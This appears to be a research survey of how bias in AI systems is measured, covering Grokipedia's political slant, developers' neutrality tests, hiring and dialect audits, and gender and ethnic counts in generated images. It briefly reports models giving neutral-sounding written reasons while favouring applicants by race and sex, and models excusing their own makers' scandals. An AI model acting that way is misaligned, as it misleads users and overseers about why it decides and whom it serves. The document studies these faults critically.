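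They call this a silent patch. xAI may have given the model a new prompt, or it may have switched the website to another model. Grok 4 Fast, a quicker version, scored the same statement at 70 through the programming interface later that month, almost exactly the score the website had started to give. Without a record of what changed, a sudden jump shows that the company did something, but not whether it changed the prompt or the model.

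### Grokipedia's biographies

Musk has called Wikipedia "Wokepedia". In October 2025 xAI launched a rival, Grokipedia, with about 885,000 articles written by Grok. Other AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, so any slant in it could reach people who never visit the site.

Koch and Posztos compared its biographies of Democratic and Republican politicians with Wikipedia's, using 1,162 politicians in February 2026 and 1,614 in November, five days after the midterm elections. A program called Political DEBATE estimated, for each sentence, the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. An article's lean is the difference between the two averages:

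lean = average probability of supporting conservatives − average probability of supporting liberals

For example, both encyclopedias report that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law against most abortions in 2019. Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling DeWine "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The program estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives at almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's.

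At first the results look like favouritism towards Republicans. In February, 89% of Republicans had a Grokipedia biography that leaned further right than their Wikipedia one, by 0.126 on average. Among Democrats the figure was 53%, and the average shift was 0.001. But Koch and Posztos then took the 1,022 politicians who had voted in Congress and placed them on a standard scale based on those votes, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative. In November the shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia followed a straight line:

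shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

A Republican at +0.5 moves right by about 0.18. A Democrat at −0.3 doesn't move, because the two terms cancel. A Democrat at −0.6 moves left by about 0.07. Many Democrats are near −0.3, so the party's average shift is close to zero.

Lean rose about twice as steeply with a politician's ideology on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia (a slope of 0.437 against 0.210), so Grokipedia amplified the pattern found on Wikipedia. The same was true among Democrats alone and among Republicans alone, which a simple preference for Republicans would not explain. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters.

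But amplification does not explain everything. The 0.067 in the formula is a shift to the right that even a politician in the exact centre would get. The average shift across all 98,013 biographies that Koch and Posztos could match, most of them not of American politicians, was only 0.002, so Grokipedia does not shift biographies in general this far to the right.

They also checked whether Grokipedia helped the candidates Musk paid to support. His committee, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 on the races of 27 Republicans in the sample. Their biographies moved right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without the committee's money. The difference is well within the margin of error, although an extra shift of up to about 0.07 remains possible. The comparison also wouldn't detect a general preference for conservatives, which would help both groups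 equally.

The main weakness is that the program scoring the sentences cannot distinguish taking a side from describing one. A plain report that a senator opposes gun control could count as support for conservatives. Wikipedia's slope may be largely due to this flaw, which would also make Grokipedia's slope steeper if its articles gave more space to policy positions. The ratio persisted among the pairs of articles closest in length, but articles of equal length can still differ in how much they say about policy. Koch and Posztos also had no encyclopedia written by another company's model for comparison, so they can't tell whether Grokipedia's steeper slope comes from xAI's choices or from language models in general.

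Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, avoided part of this problem by asking whether each article was fair to its subject. They chose 1,394 people from around the world who had served in government between 2016 and 2023, and inferred their politics from experts' ratings of their parties. Four models (Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek) then rated the articles about them in both encyclopedias from −2 (strongly biased against the person) to +2 (strongly biased in favour).

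The judges called 39% of Grokipedia's articles biased and 29.7% of Wikipedia's, and the biased articles in both were usually flattering. Grokipedia's articles were more favorable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and more critical of those from parties that support gay rights. Wikipedia's were slightly more favorable to politicians from parties that support gay rights. Even Grok rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia, though by only 0.04 points.

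Both studies found that a politician's ideology affects Grokipedia's text more than Wikipedia's, but they disagree about the left. Koch and Posztos found that Grokipedia's biographies of very liberal Democrats read as if a more liberal author had written them, which should favour those politicians. Vlahos and colleagues found that Grokipedia favoured the economic right, with no matching favour for the left. This may be because Grokipedia describes left-wing positions at length without praising them, which would affect the sentence scores but not the judges' ratings. The samples also differ, since one covers American politicians over two centuries and the other covers recent ministers in many countries.

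The judges' ratings differed widely. Claude rated 15% of Grokipedia's articles neutral and DeepSeek rated 84% neutral, and nobody has compared their ratings with people's. Taking the definition of neutrality from Wikipedia's policy might also have favoured Wikipedia. But when Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition for a sample of 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings did not change, so its wording probably mattered little.

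Neither study shows that xAI ordered a slant. The company chose to have Grok write an encyclopedia, but its instructions for the articles are unknown, so researchers can't remove one sentence from them and run Grok again to see what changes, as they could with the public chatbot.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

xAI also describes Grok as politically neutral. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further in writing down what they mean by balance. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec forbids its models to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", as Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, quote it, and its examples of steering include selective emphasis and refusing to discuss controversial topics.

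Anthropic asks Claude not to volunteer political opinions, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and to be able to state each side's case in a way that side would recognise. Some of the traits it has rewarded in training seem to be direct responses to the charge of progressive bias. These include acknowledging the importance of traditional values and institutions, and not seeing it as Claude's place to push people to question their views. The rules apply to Anthropic's own products, and businesses that build on Claude can configure it differently.

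OpenAI and Anthropic test for different faults. OpenAI's test includes emotionally charged questions, such as a conservative one that begins "Our country is being invaded". A model fails if it adopts the user's anger, even if it does so equally for both sides. Anthropic uses paired requests, and a model can pass by being equally partisan in favor of each user's side.

OpenAI reported a 30% reduction in bias for GPT-5, from a level that was already low. On the company's scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case scores were 0.138 for the earlier model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Neutral and mildly slanted questions caused little bias, while charged questions caused more, with liberal ones having a stronger effect than conservative ones.

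OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show any political bias. The rate could be much higher among political answers, because most people ask ChatGPT about other things. If one answer in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. The test also left out web search, which strongly affected Grok's choice of candidates in the Convovo test.

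In Anthropic's comparison of November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the two sides evenly in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Only Claude, Grok and Llama had their system prompts, so the conditions were not identical. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

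Claude can score highly on this test and still give the one-sided short answers that the *Washington Post* often got from it. Anthropic's main score compares the quality of what Claude writes for each party, and a model that writes equally well for both may still favour one when asked a plain question.

### Developers who mark their own work

Both companies choose the questions, write the marking scheme, run the test and publish the results, and both have reasons to want good results. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic publicised its neutrality as the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI". That pressure may explain why Anthropic publicised its policy, but it can't explain the policy itself, because the company had been rewarding balance in training since early 2024.

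Hall's objection to companies using their own models as judges applies more strongly to OpenAI, which used GPT-5 to grade answers, including GPT-5's own, and compared GPT-5 only with older OpenAI models. Anthropic also used Claude as the grader, but its results placed two competitors above Claude, and it published the questions and grading instructions and repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. The two graders agreed on 92% of individual pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise.

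Agreement between the grading models doesn't show that they are right, since they may miss the same problems. When they disagreed, it was because they applied different standards. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies in which one only said that the issue was complex and never did what the user had asked, while Claude failed such pairs. The two graders' scores differed most for Llama 4, so part of its poor score depends on which model graded it.

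Publishing the test lets outsiders run it themselves, as Phan and colleagues did, though the questions are still the ones the company chose. Anthropic has also asked three outside organisations, including the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, to review how its models handle free expression and politics.

Finke and Casper tested how AI models discuss negative news about their own makers, a subject that companies have little reason to test. Following a plan they had registered in advance, they collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and had 21 of those companies' models discuss them, using 25 differently worded requests. The models discussed competitors' scandals as well as their makers' own, so the comparison could account for some scandals being worse than others.

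Finke and Casper found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI judged their own makers more leniently than others, but found no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba. The effect was largest for xAI, at 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean a model always excused its maker and always condemned everyone else. In one of the most extreme replies, Claude Opus 4.7 was told about a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem, and it advised the user to keep the subscription.

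Newspapers whose owners stood to gain did something similar with the 1996 telecommunications law. Finke and Casper don't know whether any AI company intended the effect. A model that has learned its maker's explanations in detail might repeat them without being told to. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests cover party politics and social issues, so a model could do well on both and still give answers that protect the company that built it.

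## Testing language models for stereotypes with matched prompts

A model that treats the two main American parties evenly could still treat men and women, or black and white job applicants, differently. Researchers check for this with matched prompts. They send a model two requests that differ only in a name, a dialect or an age, and compare the answers. Economists had long used the same design to test employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with invented CVs and found that typically white names drew 50% more replies than typically black ones.

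Matched prompts avoid much of the argument about baselines, because each answer is the baseline for the other. Two applicants with the same record should get the same treatment, whatever the makeup of the workforce.

### One applicant, two CVs

For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) turned each of 2,484 anonymous CVs into twelve applications, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six ethnic groups. In one pair, an HR administrator appears as Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her), described as "understanding" and a "people manager", and as Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him), described as "technical" and a "technical lead". Both CVs list the same jobs, education and skills in the same words.

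OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, playing a recruiter, estimated a salary for each version, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation. Across all the CVs, its salary estimates averaged $899 higher for the man. Keita and colleagues ran the test on five models, each in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior HR expert. The average estimate was higher for the man in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1% to 2.8%.

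But Emily's and Ryan's CVs differ in more than sex. An employer might reasonably pay a technical lead more than a people manager, so the gap has two parts:

salary gap = effect of name, title and pronouns + effect of descriptive wording

Keita and colleagues varied each part separately, using 300 CVs and four of the models. The "male" wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The man's name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models in the ordinary recruiter role, but in only one in the senior expert role. Where this second effect was detectable, it made up between a third and three-fifths of the gap. So some models did estimate a higher salary because the applicant was a man, but the difference was smaller than the headline figure.

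### Word associations and question sets

Older tests looked at words instead of decisions. In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published a study in *Science* of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program learns for each word from the words near it in web text. The vectors for typically white names were closer to pleasant words than those for typically black names were, and men's names were closer than women's names to words about careers. No raters or written principles shaped the vectors, so the associations must have come from the text. The researchers adapted the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that psychologists still dispute what the human test measures.

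Parrish and colleagues (2022) built the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ, which contains 58,492 questions. A typical item might describe a grandfather and a grandson booking a taxi with an app, and ask who was struggling with the phone. In the ambiguous version, the right answer is that there isn't enough information. The other version adds a fact that settles the question. As *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) explains, the score for the settled questions is

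bias = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that name somebody) − 1

The bias score is 1 if the model picks the stereotyped person every time it names somebody, 0 if it does so half the time and −1 if it never does. For the ambiguous questions, Parrish and colleagues multiply this score by the share of questions the model got wrong. If a model wrongly names somebody in only 5 of 100 ambiguous questions, but picks the stereotyped person every time, it scores 0.05 × 1, or 0.05, and so looks almost unbiased.

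Current models answer most BBQ questions correctly. Wizwand's *Question Answering on BBQ (Accuracy and Token Usage)*, a page that collects published results, lists accuracies of 95.1% for GPT-5 and 96.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3 in November 2025. Anthropic still gave BBQ its own section in an early 2026 report on one of its models.

A high score may only mean that the model has learned to answer "not enough information". An employer who asks it to choose between two applicants won't accept that answer. *B-score* (2025) removed that option from BBQ, and models then showed preferences between the two people that the ordinary scoring hides. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), whose tests included 200 BBQ questions, warns that results from a programming interface may not hold in the chatbot people use.

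*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the human association test for chatbots. The model assigns one of two names to each word in a list. In an example from *Could you be wrong* (2025), the names are John and Sara, and the words include "professional" and "kitchen". According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), GPT-4 showed little or no bias on the BBQ benchmark but made stereotyped pairings in every category of the association test, most strongly for race. Larger models tended to be more biased than smaller ones.

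This is weaker evidence of prejudice than it seems, because when a model has to assign the word "kitchen" to somebody, a stereotyped choice may show only that the model has learned the stereotype. But Bai and colleagues also found stereotyped choices when models compared two candidates for a task, which is closer to actual use.

### Judging people by their dialect

A person's way of writing can suggest race without any name. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, compared models' reactions to African American English and standard American English. One of their 2,019 translated pairs of tweets contrasts "I be so happy when I wake up" with "I am so happy when I wake up". They asked models to complete a sentence about what a person who says this tends to be like, and measured the probability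 of particular adjectives. For an adjective *x*,

association = average of log [*p*(*x* | African American English) / *p*(*x* | standard English)]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after the first tweet and 0.2% after the second, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 about black Americans directly, its top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When only the dialect hinted at race, its top adjectives were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The 12 model versions in the study matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7%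 of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants already guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard English.

Hofmann and colleagues also conclude that these hidden stereotypes are more negative than any recorded in experiments on people, including white students in the 1930s. That comparison is weak because the human studies asked people openly about black Americans, while the models judged a dialect without being told about race. A fair comparison would give people the same tweets. In the trials, the models also had only the dialect to go on, so the gap might shrink if there were real evidence.

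Training with human raters seems to have changed what models say about race more than how they react to dialect. On a scale from −2 to +2, the average favourability of the top adjectives about black Americans was −0.22 for GPT-3, which was not trained this way, and +1.05 for GPT-3.5, which was. For speakers of the dialect, the average was −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-3.5 probably differed from GPT-3 in other ways too, but the pattern fits Hofmann and colleagues' explanation that developers know what open racism looks like and train against it, while few have thought to check for prejudice against a dialect.

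*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) retested the finding on Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. The models scored the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When given one tweet at a time, they rated the standard English version higher on good traits and lower on bad ones, though most of the differences were small or moderate. Showing both tweets together generally widened the gap. For DeepSeek-V3, the average difference grew by about half. Recruiters often compare applicants side by side, so a test that shows one text at a time may understate the bias.

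Naming the dialect often made the side-by-side ratings worse, which Kondapally and colleagues present as contradicting Hofmann's results. But the prompts were different. Hofmann and colleagues asked about black people, a subject developers have trained models to handle carefully, whereas "this tweet is written in African American English" mainly draws attention to the grammar. In the one-at-a-time test, the largest gaps were for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, which are partly judgements about writing, while the gap for determination was close to zero. All three models date from 2024, so the retest shows that the bias persisted in models after GPT-4, but not that the leading models of 2026 still have it.

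Some tools that developers use to clean up a model may contribute to the problem. Haq and Saldías cite Deas and colleagues, who found that automatic filters for quality and toxicity disproportionately remove African American English, leaving it in 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. They also cite Mire and colleagues, who found that reward models, which stand in for human raters, often give higher scores to standard English and are about 4% less accurate at predicting people's preferences when the text is in African American English. An engineer could install such a filter without being prejudiced against black Americans.

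### Younger women, older men

Stereotypes about age can be checked against official statistics. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found no systematic age difference between working men and women in the American census. But in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sources including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, the women were consistently younger. For celebrities, whose real ages are known, the gap was 3.3 years on Wikipedia, about 5.4 in Google Images and 6.5 on the film database IMDb. In service industries, the census showed that women were older in every year examined, while Google Images showed men as older.

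The same link appears in text. GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model with no post-training, associated a social role more strongly with old age the more strongly it associated that role with men (a correlation of 0.87). Eight other language models showed a similar pattern.

In June 2024 Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 CVs for people with male or female names in 54 occupations. On average, the women in the CVs were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. ChatGPT then scored the CVs from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age raised men's scores more than women's, so older men scored highest, although young women scored above young men.

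Guilbeault and colleagues call this amplification, which is true if the baseline is the workforce, since the age gap is about zero in the census and 1.6 years in ChatGPT's output. But ChatGPT's gap is 1.7 to 4.9 years smaller than the gap in the celebrity photographs. Neither comparison shows whether the model exaggerated the gap in GPT-4o mini's training data, because celebrities are not typical workers and a language model learns mostly from text. Testing that would require the ages of men and women in the same 54 occupations in that data, which OpenAI has not published. The evidence supports the claim that ChatGPT repeats a distortion already common in the media, but not that it makes the distortion worse.

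The effect on scores was also small. Each year of age added about 0.04 points, so being 1.6 years younger would lower a woman's score by less than a tenth of a point. Each year added roughly another 0.04 points for a man, or 1.2 points over a 30-year career. Even these small differences could matter if an employer interviews only the top few applicants and most scores are close together.

### Audits that favour women and black applicants

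Recent hiring audits have often found the opposite of what the dialect and age studies would suggest. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants for real American job advertisements. Each pair had the same record, but one applicant had a typically white name and the other a typically black one. The model answered "yes" or "no" to an interview for each. Pairs in which both got the same answer don't affect the gap, so if *W* is the number in which only the white applicant got a "yes", *B* the number in which only the black applicant did and *N* the total,

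gap = (*W* − *B*) / *N*

GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points ((953 − 443) / 24,024), about the same gap as a large experiment with human employers had found. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white applicants, and nine favoured black applicants, by up to 3 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while 10 of the 12 later models with results for sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no detectable preference by race or sex.

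Realistic detail in a prompt can create much larger gaps. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models treated applicants almost equally in a simple test that warned them against discrimination. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared when the prompt kept the warning but added a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%. The models consistently favoured black and female applicants, but gave neutral-sounding reasons for their decisions in their written reasoning.

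Karvonen and Marks then found directions in the models' internal activity that correspond to race and sex, much as Tam did for party, and fixed the activity along each direction at the midpoint between the two groups. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1, so the models had been using race and sex.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found 22 biases in favour of women and none in favour of men across six models and three tasks. It also found 21 biases in favour of ethnic minorities and none against them. But its hiring task covered only software engineering, a mostly male occupation. A model that favours women there might favour men for nursing, in which case it would be counteracting stereotypes rather than preferring women in general.

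### Correction or an unstable measure

An obvious explanation is that developers trained their models to avoid discrimination and overcorrected. Gao and colleagues lean towards this explanation, but their study included only one model from 2023, and later models differ from it in much more than post-training. A better test compares each base model with its own post-trained version, and two studies in 2026 did this with ten pairs each.

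Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, had models choose between two applicants in each of 177 occupations. Post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and black applicants 8% more often than white ones, but chose disabled applicants 6% less often than applicants without disabilities. In the matched pairs, post-training made the advantage for women and black applicants about five times as large and the penalty for disability two and a half times as large.

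Those multiples overstate how much post-training changed the models' preferences. The base models barely responded to anything in the CVs, including qualifications, and post-training also multiplied the weight on qualifications by between 3.4 and 4.5. Most of the growth in the advantage for women and black applicants could therefore come from the models responding more strongly to everything in the CVs. The base models already leaned slightly in the same directions, so post-training strengthened existing preferences. The disability penalty shrank relative to the weight on qualifications.

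Each CV in that study also had a section stating the applicant's sex, race and disability status, which could make a model respond more carefully than usual. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, signalled applicants' traits only through names and graduation dates. Post-training raised the callback rate for black and female applicants by just 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, and a few models accounted for most of that. Google's Gemma 3 went from a 7.1-point penalty for black applicants to almost none, and IBM's Granite 4 went from a 6.5-point penalty to a 1-point advantage. Without those two, the average shift for race was about zero. In Gemma and Granite, post-training seems to have corrected a bias with little or no overcorrection.

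The result also depends on what researchers ask. Four of the studies tested GPT-4o mini:

| Study | What differed | Result for GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Black or white name | Black applicants got 0.6 points more callbacks |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, pronouns and wording | Men's estimated salaries were $899 higher |
| Kondapally and colleagues | Dialect | Standard English got better ratings |
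| Guilbeault and colleagues | Male or female name | Women's CVs were 1.6 years younger |

These results are compatible. A model could have learned not to reject people with black names and still rate a tweet in African American English less favorably, or predict higher pay for men because men earn more on average. Correction by developers explains the callbacks well, where the direction is much the same across companies, but not the other three rows. The size of a gap in one test is also of little use for predicting the gap in another.

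### What developers chose and what they missed

Developers are unlikely to deliberately build a model that penalizes people for disability, age or dialect. No company would advertise such a model, and customers who used it could face lawsuits. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face claims that its screening software discriminated against black, female and older applicants.

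But post-training can make such penalties worse. Bone and colleagues found that it lowered callbacks for applicants over 45, relative to those under 35, by an average of 3.6 points, and that eight of the ten models showed a drop. In the Olmo models, whose developer publishes each stage of training, the penalty grew during the stage when the models learned from example answers. That stage also improved their matching of skills to jobs the most, so the age penalty may be a side effect of learning to pick the "best" applicant. An earlier graduation date with no extra experience can look like a slow career. This may also explain why ChatGPT gave older applicants higher scores when their CVs did show more experience.

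The models also agreed with each other more after post-training. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models would usually reject rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, this share was 20.1% for the older group and 14.5% for the younger. An older applicant could therefore be rejected by several companies even if they use different models.

Wang and colleagues traced the neglect of disability to Olmo 3's safety training examples. The examples mention disability nearly as often as race or sex, but those that argue for the group's equal standing are 34% rarer for disability than for sex and 40% rarer than for race. The comparison covers only three groups, so it is suggestive at best. If this explanation is right, developers influence the model through the kinds of discrimination they remember to train against. Stanford University (2025) reports a similar complaint from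 researchers that companies rely too heavily on simple filters. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that post-training left the ranking of groups by apparent expertise largely unchanged, so some stereotypes survive it.

The preference for women and black applicants is the finding most likely to reflect designers' views, since it fits the politics of many American technology workers. But none of these studies surveyed a developer's staff or changed who wrote the training examples. The study by Bone and colleagues covered models from ten developers, including companies in China and France and an institute in the United Arab Emirates, and the models mostly leaned the same way. Shared training data and similar safety rules are more likely causes than shared opinions among such different staffs. Neither explains why a model would show this preference only when given a description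 of a company's culture.

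## Counting who appears in generated images

A chatbot can write about a doctor without mentioning the doctor's sex, but an image generator has to draw a particular person. Researchers request many pictures of "a doctor" or "a cleaner", classify the people in them by sex and ethnic group, and compare the totals with workforce figures. Media researchers count the people in news photographs in much the same way. Unlike matched prompts, this method needs an outside baseline. Whoever classifies the images also has to judge the sex and ethnic group of invented people by their appearance.

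In an early study, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, to make 100 faces for each of ten jobs, and compared them with American labour statistics. All the generated nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants were women. Of the generated software developers, 99% were white, compared with 56% of real ones in America. Most of the generated chefs were white and most of the cooks were not, although real American cooks are more often white than chefs are.

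Bianchi and colleagues classified faces using CLIP, a model that links pictures to text. They checked whether CLIP's representation of each face was closest to its average for photographs of white, black or Asian people. Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP to interpret prompts, so the classifier could share the generator's stereotypes. Faces that looked Hispanic also had to go into one of the three groups. The 99% figure is therefore less exact than it looks, but the error would have to be very large to account for the 43-point gap.

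### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

In September 2026 a larger study, *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026), tested whether newer versions of Stable Diffusion do better. Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 pictures with four versions, covering 20 jobs and five wordings of each request. DeepFace, a free face-analysis program, labelled 76.4% of the people as men, although women hold about half of these jobs on average in the workforce figures.

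| Version | Pictures showing men | Shortfall of women, all 20 jobs | Shortfall of women, ten historically female jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points | 41.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points | 39.8 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 31.2 points | 45.9 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points | 26.0 points |

Gupta and Brown summarise this as an average shortfall of 20 to 46 points, but that range combines the lowest figure for all 20 jobs with the highest figure for only ten of them. The range for all 20 jobs is 20 to 31 points. The shortfall grew until Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used version, and then shrank. However, 98% of the pilots drawn by the newest version were male, a higher share than in the other versions.

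Scientists show how the amplification formula works on real figures. Women are 48% of American scientists and between 1% and 18% of the scientists in the pictures, depending on the version:

amplification = 48 − 18 = 30 points, at the least

amplification = 48 − 1 = 47 points, at the most

But the 48% covers very different fields. Women are about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists. If "scientist" means a physicist to most people who type it, the amplification is only 2 to 19 points.

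Gupta and Brown use the term "amplification gap" for every shortfall of women, even in jobs that women dominate. Men are 26% of American schoolteachers but 83% of the teachers in Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures. Because men are the under-represented group in that workforce, the gap is 26 − 83, or −57 points. If the images were labelled correctly, the generator reversed the stereotype of the female teacher rather than amplifying it.

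### Male nurses, or a mistake by the classifier

Gupta and Brown report that 57.6% of the people in the ten historically female jobs were men. This is hard to reconcile with the results in *Beyond the Prompt*, for which Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) generated 15,000 pictures of hospital staff with six open-weight models and labelled them by hand. In all six models, every nurse was a woman. One of the six was Stable Diffusion XL, and Gupta and Brown report that 40% of the nurses it generated were men.

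The choice of jobs explains some of the difference. Nurses were the only mostly female occupation in the hospital study, and even Gupta and Brown found that most nurses were women. Their ten "female" jobs also include cleaners, although women are 46% of cleaners in the workforce figure they used. DeepFace labelled about 87% of the cleaners as men. Without cleaners, the male share for the group falls to about 54%.

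Wording can also change the results greatly. In the hospital study, FLUX.1, a model from the German company Black Forest Labs, drew men in 5% of its "beautiful" portraits of surgeons and 67% of its "corporate" ones. Stable Diffusion 3.5's paramedics ranged from 21% to 94% male. But every nurse was a woman under all five wordings Vandewiele and colleagues tried, so wording is unlikely to explain a 40-point difference.

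The classifier is a more likely cause. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, tested DeepFace on faces that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had generated from prompts specifying a man or a woman. It recognised 99.6% of the men as men but only 51.1% of the women as women. With faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, it recognised 76.5% of the women. FairFace, another classifier, recognised at least 96.8% of the women from both versions.

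If DeepFace recognises a share *r* of the women and almost never mistakes a man for a woman, then

reported share of women ≈ *r* × true share of women

Suppose *r* is 0.6, between the two rates that Doh and colleagues measured. A set of pictures containing only female nurses would then appear to be 40% male, the share Gupta and Brown reported for Stable Diffusion XL. Across the ten historically female jobs, the true share of women would be about 71%, a majority, rather than the reported 42.4%. For scientists, the highest reported share of women would rise from 18% to 30%, still well below the workforce's 48%.

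Some evidence suggests the error is not this large. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports a much higher accuracy for DeepFace on sex, 92.7%. One of the two researchers also checked 50 pictures by eye and agreed with DeepFace on 48 of them. If the program had missed 40% of the women everywhere, about eight disagreements would have been likely. But a random 50 pictures from 20 jobs would include only two or three nurses, so the check is weak evidence about nurses.

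The hand-labelled pictures are better evidence about nurses. The finding that generators draw mostly men in jobs usually held by women is doubtful until somebody relabels the pictures behind it with a better method. The finding about scientists is much more reliable. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) made 50 pictures per job with Stable Diffusion XL and found that 4% of the scientists and all of the nurses were women.

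An audit with a wider range of jobs and a different baseline gave milder results. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) used FairFace to classify pictures of 151 occupations from five models. Three models generated more than 55% men, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 generated equal numbers of men and women, and FLUX.1 generated more women. The models did not exaggerate the gender imbalance found in German employment statistics, and four of the five showed a smaller share of men in technical jobs than the workforce has. However, these are averages for whole sectors, so a job shown only with men could cancel out one shown only with women.

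The same audit found a much stronger skew by ethnic group. With English prompts, 87% of the people FLUX.1 depicted were white. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the share rose from 68% with English prompts to 97% with German ones. DALL-E 3 was the only model for which white people made up less than half.

### The amplification paradox

Comparing generated images with the workforce can't show whether the generator exaggerated the skew in its training pictures. In theory it shouldn't, because a model learns by imitating its data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, could check this for Stable Diffusion 1.4 because that model was trained on LAION, a public collection of web pictures and captions.

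For each of 62 jobs, they took 500 training pictures whose captions mentioned the job. They also generated 500 pictures from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". If *T* is the percentage of women in the training pictures and *G* the percentage in the generated ones, then

amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

This version of the formula works whether men or women dominate a job. The average result was 12.57 points, so the model appeared to amplify the gender imbalance in its data considerably.

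Their engineer example shows what was wrong with the comparison. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the generated ones, an amplification of 15 points. But among training pictures whose captions didn't give the engineer's sex, women were also 10% of the engineers. Where the captions did give it, they were 40%. People tend to mention sex when it is unusual for the job. For example, captions gave it for 68% of female mechanics and only 30% of male ones.

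A prompt for "an engineer" resembles the captions that don't mention sex. Measured against only the pictures with those captions, the amplification is 40 − 40, or zero. The model had learned what people usually mean when a caption says only "engineer."

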